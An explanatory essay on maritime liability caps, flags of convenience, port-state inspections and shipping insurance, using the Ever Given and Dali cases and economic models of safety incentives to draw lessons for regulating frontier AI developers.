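# Shipowner liability caps, flags of convenience and port inspections: lessons for regulating frontier AI developers

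## How are ships regulated, and why compare them with AI developers?

Governments regulate merchant shipping through international treaties, most of them negotiated at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency. The country that registers a ship, its flag state, has the main duty to enforce the rules, but many flag states leave inspections to private bodies. Shipowners are largely free to choose their flag state. Any country whose port the ship enters (a port state) may also inspect it and detain it until the owner repairs serious defects. If the ship causes damage, the law generally lets the owner cap the total they must pay, however large the loss, under a rule called limitation of liability.

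Companies that develop advanced AI raise some of the same issues. They may ask legislators to cap their liability for harm, and they may be able to settle wherever the rules are mildest. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) compares settling where rules are mild with registering ships in Panama and Liberia. Shipowners have had liability caps for about three centuries and a free choice of flag for about one, so predictions about AI can be checked against shipping's record. The comparison is still only a hypothesis, and it may hold in some respects but not others.

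### One ship, many countries

The *Ever Given*, a 400-metre container ship, ran aground in the Suez Canal on 23 March 2021 and blocked it for six days. The ship's legal arrangements were fairly typical for a large merchant vessel.

Higaki Sangyo Kaisha of Japan owned 90 percent of the *Ever Given* and Luster Maritime of Panama owned the rest, according to the Panama Maritime Authority's *Marine Safety Investigation Report Grounding of MV Ever Given* (2023). Luster was itself a wholly owned subsidiary of Higaki, as the English judge Baker (2023) noted in *Smit Salvage BV & Ors v Luster Maritime SA & Anor*, the salvors' suit for their reward. Two days after the grounding, however, S&P Global (2021) named the owner as Shoei Kisen Kaisha, an associated company that acted as managing agent.

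The Hong Kong arm of Bernhard Schulte Shipmanagement, a company gCaptain (2021) describes as Germany-based, handled the ship's technical management. Evergreen Marine of Taiwan had hired the ship on a time charter, a contract under which the customer directs the ship's trade and the owner supplies the crew. All 25 crew members were Indian. The ship flew the flag of Panama and was carrying containers from Malaysia to Rotterdam.

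### Who writes the rules

IMO is responsible for more than 50 conventions and agreements. IMO's *Conventions* sorts most of them into three groups: safety, pollution, and liability and compensation. A convention binds only the governments that accept it. The central safety treaty is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS).

Such treaties were once very slow to update. Governments adopted a series of amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force. Under the 1974 version, a technical amendment instead takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the member governments, or from a group of them with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Because the second test counts tonnage, states with large registered fleets have influence over making the rules as well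 as enforcing them.

IMO itself cannot punish anyone. Its own account is blunt on the point: the organisation "has no powers to enforce conventions".

### The flag state and its surveyors

The flag state, where a ship is registered, has the first responsibility for enforcement. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship may sail under only one state's flag, and that state has exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with exceptions such as piracy. Each state sets its own conditions for registration, but the convention requires a "genuine link" between ship and state, which could be read as an obstacle to registering a Japanese-owned ship in Panama.

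In practice, the requirement of a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state does little to restrict where owners register their ships. *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* (Heidar, 2026), written by the president of the tribunal that hears disputes under the convention, describes two cases that tested the requirement, the *Saiga (No. 2)* in 1999 and the *Virginia G* in 2014. In each, a coastal state argued that it could disregard a foreign ship's nationality because the link was missing, and the tribunal rejected the argument. It read the genuine link as a duty on the flag state to exercise effective control over a ship after registering it, not as a condition the owner must meet beforehand. Critics say this reading implicitly supports flags of convenience, a pejorative term for open registries, which accept ships with foreign owners. Heidar replies that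 the tribunal decided only whether other states must recognise the flag, and left open what else might follow when a flag state cannot or will not control its ships.

The countries whose shipowners hold the most tonnage differ from those with the largest ship registers. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, measures fleets in deadweight tons, a unit of carrying capacity. At the start of 2026, owners in Greece held the most (397 million tons), followed by those in China (377 million) and Japan (243 million). The largest registers were those of Liberia (447 million), Panama (350 million) and the Marshall Islands (318 million), which together held about 45 percent of the world fleet of 2.5 billion tons.

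According to IMO's *Surveys, Verifications and Certification*, a flag state must have a qualified surveyor examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, and must check that the ship's certificates match its actual condition. But IMO acknowledges in *Implementation, Control and Coordination* that some countries lack the expertise, experience and resources to apply the conventions properly. The treaties therefore allow a flag state to delegate the work, usually to a classification society, a private body that surveys ships against its own technical rules. The American Bureau of Shipping did this work for the *Ever Given* and issued most of its certificates. Panama, its flag state, issued a few documents itself, including the one that set the minimum crew.

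Classification is older than any of the treaties. *Classification societies* (2022), a paper by the societies' international association, IACS, traces it to marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London, who formed a committee in 1760 to assess the ships they were asked to insure. The committee graded hulls by letter and equipment by number, though equipment also had letters at first, and the expression "A1" comes from these grades. Ships are now either in class or not, with no grades.

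A class certificate proves less about a ship's condition than an outsider might assume. A surveyor may board the ship only once a year and examines a sample of its structure and machinery. Between visits, the classification society depends on the owner to maintain the ship and report damage. IACS says that a class certificate is not a warranty of safety or seaworthiness. This disclaimer helps the societies avoid paying for wrecks, but it seems reasonable given how surveys work.

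### The port state

A country can inspect a ship in one of its ports even if it has no connection with the ship's owner or flag. This is called port-state control, which IMO's *Port State Control* describes as a "second line of defence" behind the flag state. The inspecting officer checks the ship's certificates first. A fuller inspection requires clear grounds for believing that the ship does not match its papers or that the crew do not know essential procedures. If the officer finds serious defects, the port state can detain the ship until the owner corrects them. Ships from countries that never joined a given convention should receive no more favourable treatment than other ships, so that owners cannot avoid the convention by registering in those countries.

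Nine regional agreements coordinate these inspections, and the United States Coast Guard runs its own system. British inspectors boarded the *Ever Given* at Felixstowe in February 2020, thirteen months before the grounding, and recorded three deficiencies. No port detained the ship between 2018 and October 2020.

### The insurer and the cap

The UK P&I Club insured the *Ever Given*'s owners against certain liabilities to third parties, such as damage to infrastructure or claims for obstruction, while other insurers covered the ship and its cargo. A P&I (protection and indemnity) club is a mutual insurer through which shipowners cover one another. Twelve such clubs share large claims through a common pool. Together they insure about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to the American Club, one of the twelve.

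*EVER GIVEN departs Great Bitter Lake* (UK P&I Club, 2021) recounts the dispute that followed the ship's refloating. The Suez Canal Authority claimed $916 million, which the club called largely unsupported. Egypt arrested the ship on 13 April, and a court in Ismailia refused to release it against a guarantee, insisting on payment in full. The ship left on 7 July, after the two sides reached a settlement. Egypt was neither the flag state nor the owner's home country, but it had bargaining power because the ship was in its waters.

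Meanwhile the owners had opened limitation proceedings in London against other claimants, asking the court to apply the liability cap. The owners of the *Dali* did the same in the United States after that ship destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Principles of liability limitation* explains that the maximum usually depends on the size of the ship and "has no relationship to the amount of damage". Governments accepted this to encourage shipping and trade, and the department admits that the older laws favoured shipowners at the expense of claimants. Many newer conventions keep the cap but try to redress the balance. They make owners strictly liable, which means that victims need not prove fault. They also require owners to insure and let victims claim directly from the insurer.

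### The comparison with AI developers

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Laws define the term more precisely, using computing power, training cost or revenue. The comparison between these companies and shipowners has three parts.

- **A cap lets an owner ignore part of the harm.** Suppose a ship could do $900 million of damage and the cap stands at $100 million (both figures are invented). The owner then owes the same for the worst accident as for one that does $100 million of damage, and has no financial reason arising from liability to care about the difference. The AI counterpart is a law that limits what a developer pays when a model causes harm. Some proposals would go further and create a liability shield, which removes liability altogether for some harms, usually on conditions.
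- **A choice of flag lets an owner choose the enforcer.** Two flag states may have accepted identical conventions and still differ in how many surveyors they employ and how willing they are to penalise an owner. The AI counterpart is a developer's choice of jurisdiction, which could mean where it incorporates, where it trains its models or where it runs them.
- **Control at the port, or by the customer, can undo that choice.** A lenient flag is worth less to an owner if the ship must still pass inspection in Felixstowe, or if the companies that hire ships send inspectors of their own (a practice known as vetting). For AI, the nearest thing to a port may be a large market. A market-access rule binds anyone who sells into a territory, wherever they are based. Another candidate is computing power, since a state that controls the supply of advanced chips or hosts the data centres could attach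 conditions to their use.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. For instance, liability caps might weaken AI developers' incentives much as they might weaken those of shipowners, while moving a frontier developer abroad might be far harder than changing a ship's flag.

### Spending, accidents and who pays

A shipping rule might change what owners spend on safety, how often accidents happen, or who bears the cost afterwards. People who argue about liability caps and flags of convenience often fail to distinguish these effects.

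The easiest effect of a liability cap to establish, even without statistics, is that it shifts losses from shipowners to others. Any loss above the cap falls on the victims, their insurers or the public. This could happen without changing anyone's conduct, for example if owners already took every precaution to protect their own ships and crews. Safety spending is much harder to observe from outside, because it is spread across training, maintenance and staffing and recorded in the accounts of private companies.

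Even if owners spend more, accident rates may not fall, because the money may not address what actually goes wrong. The *Ever Given* had valid certificates, no outstanding defects on its class record and more crew than the legal minimum. The Panama Maritime Authority, which investigated as the flag state, describes wind gusts of up to 40 knots, blown sand that cut visibility for a couple of minutes, and a canal pilot whose rudder orders were all hard to one side or the other. The Suez Canal Authority instead made allegations against the ship and its master, which the insurers disputed. If Panama's account is right, it is not obvious what extra spending by the owners would have kept the ship off the bank.

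Another weakness of the evidence on accidents is that researchers often use inspection results, which are plentiful, in place of records of casualties (the shipping term for accidents, from minor ones to total losses). Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010), in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, point out that a "vessel at risk" in this literature usually means a ship that inspectors are likely to detain, rather than one likely to have an accident. They add that the accidents an earlier inspection prevented are hard to identify.

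Data from Mejia and colleagues show that detention rates and accident rates can move in opposite directions. In about 42,000 inspections around the Indian Ocean, the share of ships detained rose from 5.6 percent in 2002 to 10.0 percent in 2008, although they report that shipping accidents were generally falling that decade. Ships in the region may have deteriorated, but inspectors may also have become stricter or better at picking out bad ships. The results for gas carriers are also hard to interpret. Inspectors found nothing wrong on two thirds of their visits to gas carriers, the best result of any type of ship. But the faults they did find were more likely to involve safety and fire equipment than faults on other ships were. Mejia and colleagues suspect that inspectors look harder at such equipment where a fire would do the most damage.

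## How does the cap on a shipowner's liability work, and when does it fail?

A shipowner who wants the cap asks a court for it, often within days of the accident. If the court agrees, the owner puts up a fixed sum, either in cash or as a letter of undertaking from its P&I club. The claimants share that fund in proportion to their proven losses and cannot recover the rest, as Smith (2015) explains in *In the Wake of the Montreal Convention*. Smith gives the example of Kimberley Birkenfeld, a windsurfer who became tetraplegic in 2002 after a small inflatable boat hit her. She claimed NZ$15 million, but because the boat was so small, its operator could cap liability at less than NZ$400,000.

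### A rule copied from competitors

The origin of the cap is obscure. *Limitation of Liability as a Risk Allocation Mechanism in Maritime Law* (MacKenzie, 2014), a lecture by a New Zealand judge, traces the first statute to Sweden's maritime code of 1667. Under that code, an owner could end their liability for a disaster by giving notice that they were abandoning the ship. The victims could then recover only from the proceeds of a court sale of the ship.

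English law had no limit until 1733. That year, a court held a shipowner fully liable for a cargo of gold bullion that the ship's master had stolen. Shipowners petitioned Parliament, complaining of hardships "to which no owners of ships are exposed in other nations". Holland, a major rival at sea, did already limit its owners' liability. Parliament quickly passed the Responsibility of Shipowners Act. According to its preamble, Britain needed more ships, but merchants were reluctant to invest in them because they could be held liable for thefts they knew nothing about.

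The first act covered only theft by the master or crew, and it capped the owner's liability at the value of the ship plus its freight (the payment for carrying the cargo). Parliament widened the cap over the next 170 years, adding deaths and injuries in 1854. By 1900 it covered damage to property of any kind, on land or water, as long as the owner was not personally at fault. Parliament also replaced the ship's actual value with a set amount per ton. The US Congress passed its own Limitation of Liability Act in 1851, also to help the national fleet attract capital, but continued to base the cap on the ship's value.

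Most of the original reasons for the cap have since weakened. An eighteenth-century owner could do little once the ship had sailed, whereas a modern owner can talk to the crew at any hour. Early claims came mainly from cargo owners and passengers, who had chosen to take part in the voyage, but modern ships can also ruin people with no connection to it, such as fishermen after an oil spill. An owner can also now protect other assets by putting each ship in its own company. MacKenzie observes that this makes the cap less necessary, but also less unusual among businesses that already have limited liability. MacKenzie doubts that anyone starting afresh would adopt the cap today.

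MacKenzie nevertheless expects the cap to survive, because the industry has arranged its insurance around it and needs uniform rules across countries. Allen (2000) argues in *Limitation of Liability* that no nation wants to be the first to expose its shipowners to unlimited liability. Parliament adopted the cap partly because the Dutch had one, and governments still keep it partly because other countries do. If legislators gave AI developers a cap to match a foreign rival's, it might be just as hard to remove.

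The main modern argument for the cap is that owners should not be liable for more than they can insure at reasonable cost, as an IMO committee reasoned when governments negotiated the 1976 convention on limitation. Smith replies that airlines once said the same. Since 2003 the Montreal Convention has made them strictly liable for passengers' deaths and injuries up to a threshold, and liable without limit above it unless they can disprove fault, yet they can still get insurance. This is a good argument for lifting the cap on death and injury claims, which is all that Smith proposes. It is weaker for property claims, because most passengers' claims are fairly modest, while a large ship can cause as much damage as destroying a motorway bridge.

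### The value of the ship, or a rate per ton

Under the US formula, the cap is the value of the owner's interest in the ship and its pending freight at the end of the voyage. In practice, this means their value after the accident. A sunken ship is worth very little, so a worse accident can mean a lower cap. For deaths, the owner of a seagoing ship may have to add up to $420 per ton. The owners of the *Dali*, the ship that hit the Baltimore bridge, tried to subtract the cost of salvage from the cap. The US Department of Justice's *United States' Claim and Answer* (2024) objected that the law obliged them to remove the wreck anyway.

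Much of the rest of the world uses the 1976 London convention, which many countries apply with its 1996 Protocol. Both base the cap on gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, and set it in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit based on several currencies. Smith gives the Protocol's scale for death and injury claims and reports that IMO's legal committee raised the limits by 51 percent from June 2015 to reflect inflation. The table applies the raised scale to a ship of 95,000 gross tons, roughly the size of the *Dali*.

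| Gross tonnage | Rate since June 2015 | Amount for 95,000 tons (million SDR) |
|---|---|---|
| First 2,000 | 3.02 million SDR in total | 3.02 |
| 2,001 to 30,000 | 1,208 SDR per ton | 33.82 |
| 30,001 to 70,000 | 906 SDR per ton | 36.24 |
| Above 70,000 | 604 SDR per ton | 15.10 |
| **Total** | | **88.18** |

Property claims have a separate fund at half these rates, or about 44 million SDR. At the March 2024 exchange rate of about $1.32 to the SDR, the two funds would have held roughly $116 million and $58 million. The US formula produced $43.7 million for the *Dali*, plus perhaps $40 million for deaths. The London scale would therefore have given the victims about twice as much, but either sum would have covered only a small fraction of the loss. The Department of Justice later put the economic loss at $5 billion or more, according to Container News' *Dali owners settle USD 2.25 billion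 Maryland claim*.

The *Dali* flew the flag of Singapore, but US courts apply the US limit to claims brought before them, whatever the ship's flag. The Supreme Court set this rule in 1914 in litigation over the *Titanic*. Allen considers it outdated and would prefer a test that weighs a case's connections with each country. While the rule stands, an owner cannot obtain a lower cap in American courts just by changing flag.

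### Breaking the cap

In the United States, claimants must first prove that negligence or an unseaworthy ship caused their loss. To keep the cap, the owner must then prove that the fault occurred without its "privity or knowledge", meaning roughly that it neither took part in the fault nor knew of it. In one case that Allen describes, people on a ship's bridge carelessly caused an accident. The company was liable for their actions but kept its cap.

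When the owner is a company, the court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. This is generally a manager with authority over the part of the business where the fault arose. Courts originally asked only what the owner knew, but in 1932 the Supreme Court ruled that an owner who gives safety instructions must also check that the staff follow them. Since then, courts have also asked what the owner should have known.

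The test is even stricter for deaths and injuries, because the law treats the owner as knowing whatever the ship's master knew at the start of the voyage. As a result, the cap can apply to only some of the claims from one accident. After the loss of the *Mormackite*, a court in 1959 denied the owner a cap against claims for dead seamen but allowed it against the cargo owners.

US courts refused the cap in most of the limitation cases that reached judgment between 1953 and 1996. Allen cites a Maritime Law Association count of 166 such cases, in which courts granted the cap in 63 and refused it in 103. The 38 percent success rate can't be applied to owners in general, because disputes that settle may differ from those that go to judgment. The small number of judgments, about four a year, suggests that owners mostly use the cap as a bargaining position.

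The London convention makes the cap much harder to break. The claimant has to prove that the owner personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly while actually knowing that it would probably result. Smith notes that many commentators call this test "almost unbreakable". Governments adopted it in 1976 together with much higher limits, after inflation had eroded the old ones and courts had become more willing to find owners at fault. Someone harmed by a deckhand's mistake will usually recover more under the convention, but someone harmed by a defect that head office should have found may do far better in an American court.

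Shipowners used to find the American test easier to pass if their head office heard little from its ships, because they could plausibly deny knowing about the ships' faults. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which governments added to the SOLAS treaty in 1994 and phased in between 1998 and 2002, makes ignorance harder to claim. Each company that operates ships must have written safety procedures, a system for reporting accidents and breaches of the code, and internal audits. It must also appoint a "designated person ashore" who monitors the safety of each ship and has direct access to top management.

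Some lawyers thought the code would in effect abolish the cap in the United States. Allen was more cautious because the code gives the designated person access to management but no authority, so this person may rank too low for their knowledge to count automatically as the company's. Under ordinary agency law, the company would still be treated, after a reasonable time, as knowing what this person actually knew, but not what they merely should have known. A cap for AI developers with a similar knowledge test would depend on what the law required companies to record and who had to read it.

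### The *Dali*

Grace Ocean owned the *Dali* and Synergy Marine managed it. Both companies are Singaporean. On 26 March 2024 the ship lost power twice while leaving Baltimore and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. Six days later the two companies asked a federal court in Maryland to clear them of liability or, failing that, to cap it at about $43.7 million.

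The federal government claimed about $103 million, mostly for the emergency response and clearing the channel. The US Department of Justice argued that the cap did not apply to its claims under the statutes on blocked waterways and oil pollution, and that even if it did, it should fail because the companies knew of the faults. According to the department's filing, a previous captain had reported "heavy vibration" to Synergy, and the crew had braced a shaking transformer with a metal cargo hook. The department also alleged that the companies saved money by fuelling the generators with a pump meant for flushing pipes, which could not restart by itself after a blackout.

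In October 2024 the companies settled this claim for about $102 million, nearly the full amount. The settlement is weak evidence about the knowledge test, because the cap may not have applied to most of the claim.

Maryland's claim was a better test, since a destroyed bridge is property damage, which the cap covers. The state first tried to stop Synergy from using the cap, arguing that a manager is not an owner. Insurance Journal reports that the judge, James Bredar, refused in January 2026 and let both companies go to trial on the question. The trial was to last sixteen days from 1 June and deal only with the cap. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs expected it to guide later cases involving large accidents.

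Maryland settled before the trial began. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026) puts the amount at $2.25 billion (some press reports say $2.5 billion), about 51 times the proposed cap. The death and injury claims also settled, on terms that remain private. On 1 June Judge Bredar postponed the trial indefinitely, so no court had ruled on the cap before these settlements.

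In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged Synergy, a related company in India and a technical superintendent with conspiracy, failing to report a known hazard, obstruction and making false statements. According to The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (2026), lawyers for the city and county of Baltimore, which had not settled, argued that a conviction would prove that the companies could not use the cap.

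The cap may well have reduced what Maryland got in its $2.25 billion settlement, even though nobody ever applied it. Suppose the state could have collected $3 billion if the cap failed and at most $43.7 million if it held. The settlement would then match the expected result of a trial if the cap had about a 75 percent chance of failing. If the state could have collected $5 billion when the cap failed, the same settlement would imply only about a 44 percent chance of failure. This rough calculation ignores legal costs and the companies' wish to avoid a public trial while facing criminal charges.

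### What limited the payments

Insurance probably mattered more. The International Group of P&I Clubs shares claims among its members up to $100 million and buys up to $2 billion of reinsurance above that, with a further layer for "overspill" claims. Shortly after the accident, S&P Global (2024) estimated that the group and its reinsurers could pay at most $3.1 billion.

The group has since estimated the insured loss at $2.8 billion or more. *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* (Insurance Business, September 2026) reported that about $300 million of the top layer remained, which is consistent with that estimate. One accident had used about nine tenths of the available cover. One reinsurer at first declined to pay $180 million, and the clubs had to fund the gap until it reversed its decision.

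The Maryland Attorney General says the state examined the companies' resources, including their insurance limits, and concluded that the settlement recovered as much from them as possible. Other considerations, such as Grace Ocean's argument that Maryland had failed for decades to protect the bridge's piers, may have lowered the figure. But if the companies had had few assets and little insurance, breaking the cap would have gained the state almost nothing. AI developers' insurance could also matter as much as any limit in a liability law.

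Maryland also intends to pursue the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, which federal accident investigators found partly at fault. The *Dali*'s owner and manager sued Hyundai too, but a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed their case in August 2026, holding that it belonged elsewhere. In late October they asked an appeals court to revive it, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*.

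Many businesses that lost money when the port closed would get nothing even if there were no cap. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock had negligently damaged a ship's propeller, putting the ship out of service for two weeks. The people who had hired the ship sued for the profits they lost in that time, and the Supreme Court rejected their claim because they did not own the ship. Under the rule that grew out of this case, a victim of negligence generally cannot recover economic losses unless the accident physically damaged something in which the victim had a property interest.

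On 25 August 2026 Bredar applied the rule to the remaining claims and dismissed most of them. The dismissed claims included those of longshoremen who had missed work, a sugar refiner, and a shipping company whose vessels could not reach their berth (*Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*, The Maritime Executive). *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) lists the claims that survived: the city's claim for a water main under the river, the county's claim for its waterways and shoreline, and four claims for damaged cargo.

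The *Robins* rule is harsher than a cap for the people it excludes, because they get no share of any fund, even if they can show that senior managers knew about the negligence. The rule in effect shields defendants from liability for economic loss. This could matter a good deal for AI, because a model that shut down a port's computers without physically damaging anything would cause mainly that kind of loss.

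## What should a cap do to spending on safety, in theory?

A cap changes who pays after an accident. It may also make accidents more likely, depending on how it affects what owners spend on safety beforehand. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) developed economists' standard model of that spending choice, for people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause. A legal cap can take the place of the assets in the model, because both limit what an owner can lose.

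### The owner's choice

Let x be the amount an owner spends on safety and p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, though by less with each extra dollar. The accident does harm H, and the law caps the owner's liability at L. An owner who is strictly liable, and who cares only about average cost, will choose x to minimise

x + p(x) × min(H, L)

where min(H, L) is the smaller of the two. The full cost to everyone, including the victims, is x + p(x)H. If L is at least as large as H, the two sums are identical and the owner spends the right amount.

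If the cap L is smaller than the harm H, the owner spends too little on safety. Society does best when the last dollar spent on safety reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar, or −p′(x)H = 1. At that point, the same dollar reduces the owner's expected payment by only L/H of a dollar, so the owner stops spending earlier. If the cap is 5 percent of the harm, for example, that dollar saves the owner only five cents.

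Suppose a safety measure costs $5 million and cuts the chance of an accident that would do $1,000 million of damage from 2 percent to 1 percent (all figures are invented). The measure saves society $10 million in expected damage, twice its cost. But an owner whose liability is capped at $50 million saves only $0.5 million in expected liability, and so will not buy it. The owner would save money only if the cap exceeded $500 million, so raising it from $50 million to $400 million would give victims more money without making this accident any less likely.

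Owners also face losses other than liability, such as losing the ship or future customers, and these add to the amount at stake. If the accident would also cost the owner $100 million in uninsured losses of this kind, a cap of just over $400 million would be enough. Even with a low cap, an owner would still pay for cheap precautions. If the same measure cost $400,000, the owner with the $50 million cap would buy it.

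A cap most weakens the incentive to take precautions that limit the size of an accident. Suppose some equipment would reduce the harm from $1,000 million to $300 million but leave the 2 percent chance of an accident unchanged. The equipment is worth $14 million to society but nothing to the owner, who would owe $50 million for an accident either way. For an AI developer, the counterpart might be the ability to withdraw a faulty model quickly. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) reworked Shavell's model for precautions that reduce the size of the harm, and found that it could be best to ban people with too few assets from the activity altogether.

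The cap also encourages too much risky activity. Without any precautions, the expected harm in the example is $20 million, but the owner with the $50 million cap expects to pay only $1 million. A trade that earns $3 million before accident costs will look worthwhile to this owner, although the expected harm is far greater than the earnings.

All these figures assume strict liability and a cap that always holds. If owners are liable only when negligent, they have a stronger incentive to take care, because an owner who takes the required measure owes nothing. The measure would then be worth its cost to the owner once the cap exceeded $250 million, half the earlier figure. Shavell shows more generally that a negligence rule can lead people to take proper care even when they could not pay for the full harm.

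A cap that may fail in court also weakens the incentive to spend on safety less than its dollar amount suggests. An owner who thinks a court is about 48 percent likely to reject the $50 million cap faces an average bill of just over $500 million after the accident, which is enough to justify the safety measure. American courts refused the cap in more than 48 percent of the judgments that Allen counted. But the risk of losing the cap strengthens the incentive only if the owner has the money to pay.

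### One-ship companies

An owner with $50 million in assets and no insurance will treat a liability of $1 billion the same as one of $50 million. This is called the judgment-proof problem. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets. The company might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company cannot lose more than it has. The owner's stake is the smallest of the harm, the legal cap, and the owner's assets plus insurance.

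Shipping groups can make their owners judgment-proof by putting each ship in its own company. i-law's *Security over shares*, a chapter from a textbook on ship mortgages, describes a company with no other business and almost no other assets, set up to confine liabilities to itself and its ship. Lenders normally write restrictions into the loan to keep it that way, because a bank that has lent money against one ship does not want that ship exposed to claims arising from another.

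The parent group, as a shareholder, normally loses only what it invested in the company. If the ship survives the accident, victims can ask a court to seize and sell it. If it sinks, they may have nothing to claim against except insurance. They usually can't seize the group's other ships either. *Arrest of associated ships from a common law perspective* (Karimov, 2024) explains that conventions of 1952 and 1999 allow a claimant to arrest other ships belonging to whoever is liable, but a one-ship company has no others. Only South Africa has introduced separate rules for arresting the ships of associated companies.

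Banks can protect themselves with a mortgage, but oil spill victims have no contract with the owner in which to ask for security. Christodoulou, whose book on one-ship companies is reviewed on i-law, puts unpaid crew in the same weak position, even though they have a contract.

*Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020) reports that one-ship companies made up 90 percent of the world's registered shipowners in 2020. Their share of ships must be lower. If 90 out of 100 owners had one ship each and the other ten had ten each, one-ship companies would own 90 out of 190 ships.

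Vuillemey also has some evidence that owners use this structure to avoid liability, though there could be innocent reasons for it. In data on 1,715 large ships that ended their service between 2000 and 2019, groups were more likely to hold a ship through a separate company if it was larger, older or had a single hull, all traits likely to make accidents costlier or more frequent. Groups were also more likely to move a ship to a new subsidiary in the three months after a port detained it. Lenders generally prefer one-ship companies, but that hardly explains the timing, because a detention would not obviously change their preference. These findings do not establish that the groups spent less on safety.

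The theory has an exception for owners whom an accident would bankrupt. Money they spend on safety is no longer there for victims to claim, so precautions in effect cost them less. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that such owners might even take too much care, but that the effect matters less when accidents are unlikely.

A large AI developer has more to lose than a one-ship company. It could still be unable to pay the damages from a big enough disaster, and it might also be able to put a risky product in a separate subsidiary.

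### What insurance changes

Owners with few assets have little reason to insure voluntarily. If a one-ship company worth $50 million bought $1,000 million of cover, 95 percent of its premium would go toward losses it would never have had to pay. Shipowners still insure, partly because several conventions require it.

Insurance can make owners less careful because the insurer pays for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Shavell points out that it can affect even people whom an accident would bankrupt with or without insurance. Someone with $200,000 who pays a premium of $30,000 has only $170,000 left to lose, so they have slightly less reason to be careful.

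Whether insurance weakens safety overall depends on what the insurer can observe. If it can see that an owner has taken a precaution, it can charge a lower premium. The table applies this to the $5 million measure, assuming premiums equal expected claims.

| Owner's situation | Owner's saving from the measure | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully liable, uninsured, with enough assets | $10 million | Yes |
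| One-ship company worth $50 million, uninsured | $0.5 million | No |
| Fully liable and insured; insurer can see the measure | $10 million | Yes |
| Fully liable and insured; insurer cannot see it | Nothing | No |
| $50 million cap, insured; insurer can see the measure | $0.5 million | No |

The last row shows why insurance cannot make up for a low cap. An insurer will not give a $10 million discount for preventing an accident that would cost it only $50 million.

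Billah (2008) is more optimistic about insurers, and argues in *Incentive Effect of Liability Rules in the Presence of Liability Insurance* that liability with insurance produces better care than liability alone. Insurers know more than courts about how likely accidents are, how much they cost and what it takes to prevent them. They can require owners to disclose risks, vary the premium, and refuse to pay if an owner breaks a safety condition. They can also make the owner pay a deductible on each loss, or inspect the ship.

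These tools probably work better for some precautions than for others. A deductible of $1 million gives an owner a good reason to avoid frequent small claims, but adds only $10,000 to the value of the measure in the table. Insurers can easily check whether a ship has a spare generator, but not how tired its officers are. Shavell makes a similar distinction between safety devices and staff training. P&I clubs also share their largest claims, so a club that overlooks a careless member bears only part of the cost.

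### Does insurance need a cap?

The cap may once have substituted for insurance. *Effects of Insurance's Absence or Presence on Maritime Liability Law* (Billah, 2009) argues that before owners could insure, the cap reassured cautious investors by moving part of the risk to the victims. Now that insurance is widely available, Billah thinks the cap mainly weakens the incentive to take care, and recommends abolishing it.

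Insurers that may refuse to cover an unlimited risk can set a maximum in the policy, whatever the law says. The legal cap also protects the owner's remaining assets, but a one-ship company has few. Billah also notes that the P&I clubs could together cover up to $5.4 billion per incident in 2009. The need for insurance might justify a cap in the billions, but it hardly explains one below $200 million, which the owners of the *Dali* would have had under the London convention. The insurance argument for a cap may be stronger for AI, because insurers have long experience of shipping losses and very little of losses caused by AI.

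A law that requires insurance has to name a sum, but that sum can be a minimum amount of cover without capping what victims can recover.

If a one-ship company must carry $1,000 million of insurance, victims no longer depend on what the company owns. The law can also let them claim directly from the insurer, which then generally cannot refuse to pay on the ground that the owner broke the terms of the policy. Billah argues that compulsory insurance curbs the tendency to keep assets low, and that direct claims further deter negligence. But direct claims also weaken insurers' safety conditions, because insurers must pay the victims first and then try to recover the money from a company that may have none. Insurers therefore have to rely more on premiums and on checking the ship beforehand.

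If insurers cannot check how careful owners are, compulsory insurance may make owners less careful. Shavell describes a company with $200 million in assets that must buy a $1 billion policy. Once insured, the company may not bother with better training that it might otherwise have paid for to protect its assets. The premium can still discourage risky activity, since an owner would give up a trade that earns $3 million if the premium were $20 million. Shavell also discusses extending liability to parent companies and regulating safety directly, which rely less on the injurer's own assets.

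### The case for a cap

A cap might be worth having even if it makes ships less safe, because liability can also discourage useful activity. Jin and Kite-Powell (1999), in *On the optimal environmental liability limit for marine oil transport*, modelled this for foreign tankers carrying oil to the United States. The tankers can work elsewhere, so higher liability for spills means fewer ships and more expensive oil. The best limit is where, if it were raised further, Americans would lose as much from reduced shipping as they would gain from higher payments and lower risk.

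In Jin and Kite-Powell's main simulation, this limit was $0.38 per ton of oil carried, while spills did an average of $0.85 of damage per ton. Tanker owners would pay $0.24 of that on average, and the public would bear the other $0.61. The data were rough, and they present the figures only as an illustration.

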